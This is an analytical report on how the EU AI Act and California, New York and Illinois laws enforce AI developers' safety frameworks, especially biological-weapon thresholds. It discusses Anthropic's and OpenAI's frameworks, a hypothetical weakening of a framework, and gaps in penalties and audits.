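Anthropic warned investors in early November that it might rewrite the policy again and that it could soon reach its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, according to the newsletter briefing *Anthropic* (Ghosts in the Machine, 2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on November 10 that it had reached that threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models, having written a day earlier that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold.

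That could matter for biology, because a model above the research threshold can trigger the mandatory outside review, which would cover the whole Risk Report, including its sections on weapons. But the review requirement applies when Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold, so a forecast about future models doesn't appear to trigger it.

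## Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

Four laws attach legal consequences to safety frameworks, which began as voluntary policies. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines since August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require frameworks and annual audits from 2028. All four laws cover biological weapons, but none sets a biological threshold.

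### California's definition of a catastrophe

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) puts its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it protects models that reach them. It must also cover security for unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors, and risks from models the company uses only internally.

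A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model can do this, for example, by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The 50-person figure is far below the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's first policy and in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

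The definition also excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot, to show that information from its model is excluded. This baseline, like Google's, has no fixed date.

Developers choose their own thresholds and describe how they chose them, so 50 casualties is not a trigger. If a developer chose a threshold that covered only weapons able to kill thousands, the attorney general could argue that its framework misses much of what the Act calls catastrophic. A court would have little guidance, because the Act doesn't say how low a threshold must be.

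According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an auditor every year to report on whether they had followed their own protocol. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that the bill's backers dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns. The final text requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" each subject.

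### New York's retreat and Illinois' auditors

New York's law also became milder. The original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, required a "safety and security protocol". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the protocol had to specify protections against "critical harm" and detail the developer's tests. When she signed the bill, Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced the protocol with a framework like California's. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so that a first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million and each later one at most $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New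 York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) published that January, copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It is slightly firmer about what a framework must contain, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" its thresholds. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules on reporting and publication, and that could require developers to send it their frameworks.

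The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes the independent audit requirement that California had dropped. A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary.

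The Illinois audit is a stronger check than any the companies had accepted voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, committed to outside review of its Risk Reports only in limited cases. The Illinois auditor assesses whether the developer has complied with the Act, including by following its own framework. An auditor who found that a promised biological filter was switched off would have to report it, but would have no clear duty to report that the promised filter was too weak.

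The auditors may be as hard to find as the outside reviewers Anthropic wanted for its Risk Reports, and firms have only until January 2028 to build the expertise.

### Europe regulates the risk as well as the document

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". One example is lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, according to a European Commission press release quoted by ASIS International. The Future of Life Institute explains that providers can voluntarily use the Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Providers that don't sign must still show compliance in some other way.

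The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the Code on catastrophic risks, often requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods. They may use a less advanced method only if it "conclusively" rules out the risk. Uncertainty therefore counts against the developer, as it did under Anthropic's 2024 default rule before the company dropped it.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, shows what a compliant document might contain. Developers must always assess CBRN risk, which includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. Increasing impact can cover help to trained people, whom OpenAI's High level has left out since April 2025. For each risk, the developer defines capability tiers, including at least one that its models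 haven't reached, and goes ahead only when it judges the risk acceptable. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe how to define the tiers or which protections go with them.

METR's template also has a condition similar to the companies' competitor clauses. Its strict security measures apply only to models at least as capable as some model that anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a weaker model. But a rival can then reduce the developer's obligations by publishing a powerful model.

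CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices" if companies adopt it widely. That is plausible for the process of assessing risk, but in Europe, as in the American states, the developer makes the initial decision about the biological threshold.

### What a developer must do when it changes its mind

| | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
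|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the biological threshold | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Duty after a change | Changelog saying how and why; unredacted text to the EU's AI Office | Publish new text and a justification | Same as California | Same as California |
| Deadline | Five business days after the change is confirmed | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
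| Independent audit of compliance | No annual audit | No | No | Yearly |

In the three states, the 30-day rule applies only to a "material modification", which the acts don't define. A developer that wanted to avoid the rule would have reason to call its change a clarification. Anthropic used that word in a system card to describe its May 2026 redefinition of CB-2.

The American penalties are small. For a company that barely meets California's revenue test, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a much smaller share. The Californian Act also doesn't specify how to count violations, so a filter that is off for four months might count as one violation or many.

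### A hypothetical rewrite in March 2028

Suppose all four laws apply to a developer whose framework requires a filter on every biological conversation once a model can significantly help novices. On March 1, 2028, the developer adopts a new version that requires the filter only once a model can replace a leading specialist and exempts business customers. On March 9, it releases a more capable model.

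In the three states, the developer has until March 31 to publish and justify the new framework. It must publish a transparency report on the model by March 9, with a summary of its risk assessments under the framework. The public could therefore read that the model is below the biological threshold and not learn until 22 days later that the threshold had moved. The acts don't require notice before the change, and they don't settle whether the old published text still binds the developer in the meantime.

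If the developer removed the filter in February, it would break its own framework and could face a fine, but it would comply if it rewrote the framework first.

No state official could stop a developer from weakening its framework, because none of the three acts lets an official reject a framework for being weak. The attorney general can sue for a penalty if the developer misses the deadline, makes a materially misleading statement or violates its own framework. New York and Illinois forbid large developers from operating without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers identity, ownership and contact details. In Illinois, the next audit would check whether the developer followed the new version of its framework.

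California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even when the company has broken no rule. Such a report could alert the attorney general to a dangerous change in a framework, but it wouldn't reverse the change.

In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office would receive the new text, with reasons, within five business days. More importantly, the developer's duty to mitigate systemic risk comes from the AI Act, so it remains when the framework changes. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask a provider to add protections if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, and can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It could fine a provider that refused. However, the Commission would have to build its case for intervening after the release, and the evidence on biological uplift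 is seldom clear.

### Two documents at each company

Anthropic put its legally enforceable commitments in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, rather than in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It said the new framework covers SB 53 and other regulations, while the older policy would remain voluntary and express its view of best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to set out a compliance plan for the California law.

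The compliance framework has tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for cyber attacks. Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy in February 2026, so the framework as first published covered more kinds of weapon than the voluntary policy has since then. That doesn't make the framework's protections stronger, because how demanding a tier is depends on the safeguards attached to it.

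OpenAI has similarly separated its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal duties, from its Preparedness Framework. California's definition includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels no longer cover, so OpenAI's legal framework has to cover more than those levels do.

The division affects which promises have legal weight. On February 24, 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause from its voluntary policy. The attorney general could argue that this policy is also a "frontier AI framework", since the Act defines one as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. Anthropic would reply that the Act requires one framework and that it has named it. Even if Anthropic is right, the law still partly covers its voluntary policy, because the ban on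 materially misleading statements applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### How the law would treat a real lapse

Anthropic's contractor platforms lacked biological filters until April 2026, which makes them a useful test of SB 53, in force since January. The Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. This lapse does not seem to qualify, because the relevant categories require actual harm and Anthropic found no clear misuse.

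Giving contractors access might not count as deployment, because the Act excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model, which is what the contractors were there to do. Anthropic's February report also understated the risk, but the Act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The strongest case against Anthropic would be that it failed to follow its compliance framework, and that would depend on what Anthropic promised in it about contractor access.

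Outsiders may learn little about such cases from the state, because its annual reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. From January 2027, California's emergency services office will publish a report on incidents each year, and the attorney general will publish one on employees' disclosures.

### A floor, or a mirror

Anthropic supported SB 53 and argues that it sets a minimum standard. Responsible developers already published frameworks and test results, and the law ensures that they can't abandon these practices "quietly" when models become more capable or competition intensifies. In its endorsement of the bill, Anthropic also pointed to the financial penalties for breaking a framework's commitments. This account is fair, since a developer could have withdrawn its framework altogether or ignored it before 2026, and doing either is now illegal in California.

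Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) replied that "mere transparency is insufficient". It noted that several companies had reported that year that their models posed new risks of enabling biological threats. On this view, the law mostly enforces whatever the company chose to write. The hypothetical rewrite supports the critics, since whether the same release violates the law depends on a text that the developer controls.

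The critics could also point out that fining a company for breaking its own commitments gives it a reason to make vaguer ones. A developer that promises 200 hours of testing by outside experts and does only 150 is much easier to catch than one that fails to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Keeping a voluntary policy alongside the legal one may limit this effect, since a company can be ambitious in the voluntary policy and careful in the legal one, but its ambitious promises would then have the least legal protection.

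These laws set the firmest minimum requirements on procedure, where a missing document or a late justification is easy to prove, and the weakest on how high a developer can set a biological threshold. The European duty to mitigate comes closest to a minimum requirement on substance, but its strictness will depend on what the Commission is prepared to call unacceptable.

Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation both want a federal law, but they disagree about what it should require. Anthropic has proposed a national transparency standard similar to California's SB 53, with flexible requirements that don't lock in particular technical methods. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks copying California's law nationally would fall short. The choice could also affect the states, since SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.
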